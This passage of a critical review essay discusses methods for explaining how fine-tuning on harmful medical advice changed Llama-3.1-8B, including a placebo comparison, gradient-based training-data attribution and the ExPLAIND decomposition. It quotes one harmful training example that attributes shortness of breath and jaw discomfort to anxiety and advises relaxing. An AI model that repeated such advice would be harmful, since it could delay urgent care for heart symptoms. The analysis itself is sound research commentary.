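In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original model recommend urgent care more often. The phrase had almost no effect on the model trained on harmful advice, and no significant effect on a placebo model trained on creative writing. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the harmful advice was not specifically responsible for the lost sensitivity, but the evidence is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The placebo's rate of recommending urgent care still rose by about 4 points (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 12.9), so it may have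 kept much of the original model's sensitivity.

### Are such explanations necessary?

One of the three objections Ciaperoni and colleagues answer is that testing behaviour is enough. They reply that tests only describe what changed and can't predict later shifts or guide a repair. This reply undervalues controlled tests, because their own best evidence about the cause, the comparison with the placebo, uses only the models' outputs. Looking inside the model does help with repair. For example, subtracting a direction they found at layer 22 moved the harmful model's answers towards safer advice. They did not test whether an explanation can predict a later shift.

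The argument against the claim that explaining a single checkpoint is enough is much stronger, because nobody can identify a change from its result alone. This argument doesn't rule out applying the same methods to both checkpoints, and doing so produced the result for "mild".

The last objection is that researchers already have methods for comparing checkpoints. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that these methods lack common standards for showing that a difference is stable, specific to the training, and relevant to behaviour. This is fair, but it means they contribute a set of requirements rather than a new way to explain models. Every tool in their experiment already existed, and Minder and colleagues had already compared features and tested how those features affect behaviour, though without a placebo. Ciaperoni and colleagues also leave one of their own requirements unmet, because they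 did not analyse any checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning and so can't say when the shift began.

### Tracing a change to training examples

Researchers can use a placebo to show that a dataset caused a change, and training-data attribution to try to identify which examples were responsible. Ciaperoni and colleagues first looked for training examples that resembled one of the harmful model's answers, but resemblance doesn't show that an example influenced the model. They then compared gradients.

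A training step on example k moves the weights by −η g_k, where g_k is the gradient of the loss on that example and η is the learning rate. If g is the gradient of the loss on the answer being explained, the step changes that loss by approximately

−η (g · g_k).

With gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.01, the change is −0.24, so training on the example also makes the answer more likely. Ciaperoni and colleagues ranked examples by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.96 here. The top-ranked example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, and its answer attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and advised relaxing.

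Most of the other top ten examples also advised delay. The whole dataset consisted of harmful advice, so this would be better evidence if we knew how many of ten random examples advised delay. Retraining once without the top examples and once without the same number of random ones would directly test the top examples' influence.

A single comparison of gradients also ignores how the weights changed along the way. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a model's prediction exactly among its training examples, training steps and weights. After N steps, the prediction for input x is

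f_N(x) = f_0(x) − Σ Σ T_s(x) · U_s(k) − Σ T_s(x) · R_s.

Here U_s(k) is the part of the update at step s that comes from training example k, and R_s is the part that comes from weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. T_s(x) is the average gradient of the prediction along a straight line between the weights before and after the step. This average resembles integrated gradients, but the path runs through the weights rather than the input.

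For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. Training on example A raises the weight from 0 to 1, and then training on example B raises it to 1.5. For an input of 2, the final prediction is 3, of which 2 comes from A and 1 from B. To explain the difference between two checkpoints, a researcher adds up only the contributions from the training steps between them.

Eichin and colleagues used the method to study a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. The model first memorised its training examples and only later learned to solve new ones. The scores suggested that the middle layers had developed a general solution before the outer layers adapted to it. To test this, the researchers copied the attention layer and the first linear layer from the finished model into new models, which then solved unseen problems within 200 training steps.

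They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Until about step 60,000, the feed-forward blocks contributed most to lowering the loss, and attention layers became more important afterwards. This analysis was less direct because the researchers had 37 checkpoints rather than every step, so they simulated one new update at each. The scores reproduced the effect of those updates almost perfectly, but they don't account for the real training between checkpoints. To save computation, the researchers also combined the training texts, so they couldn't trace the result to individual ones.

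An exact division of credit still doesn't show what would have happened without an example. If a dataset contains the same review twice, the two copies may share the credit, yet removing one may make little difference because the model can learn the same thing from the other. Eichin and colleagues used image models to test how well their scores for training data predict what would happen without particular examples. The scores performed about as well as TracIn, an older method that compares gradients, and slightly worse than another method called TRAK, but none of the methods did well.

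The decomposition also works for activations inside a model, so it could extend the analysis of the LSTM fine-tuned on film reviews. TX-Ray can find a neuron whose profile changed, and this method could calculate how much each review contributed to the change in that neuron's response to a given word. A researcher would need the weights and gradients from throughout fine-tuning, which is practical for a small network but less so for a large one. To find out whether the neuron would have changed without a particular group of reviews, the researcher would still have to train the network again without them.
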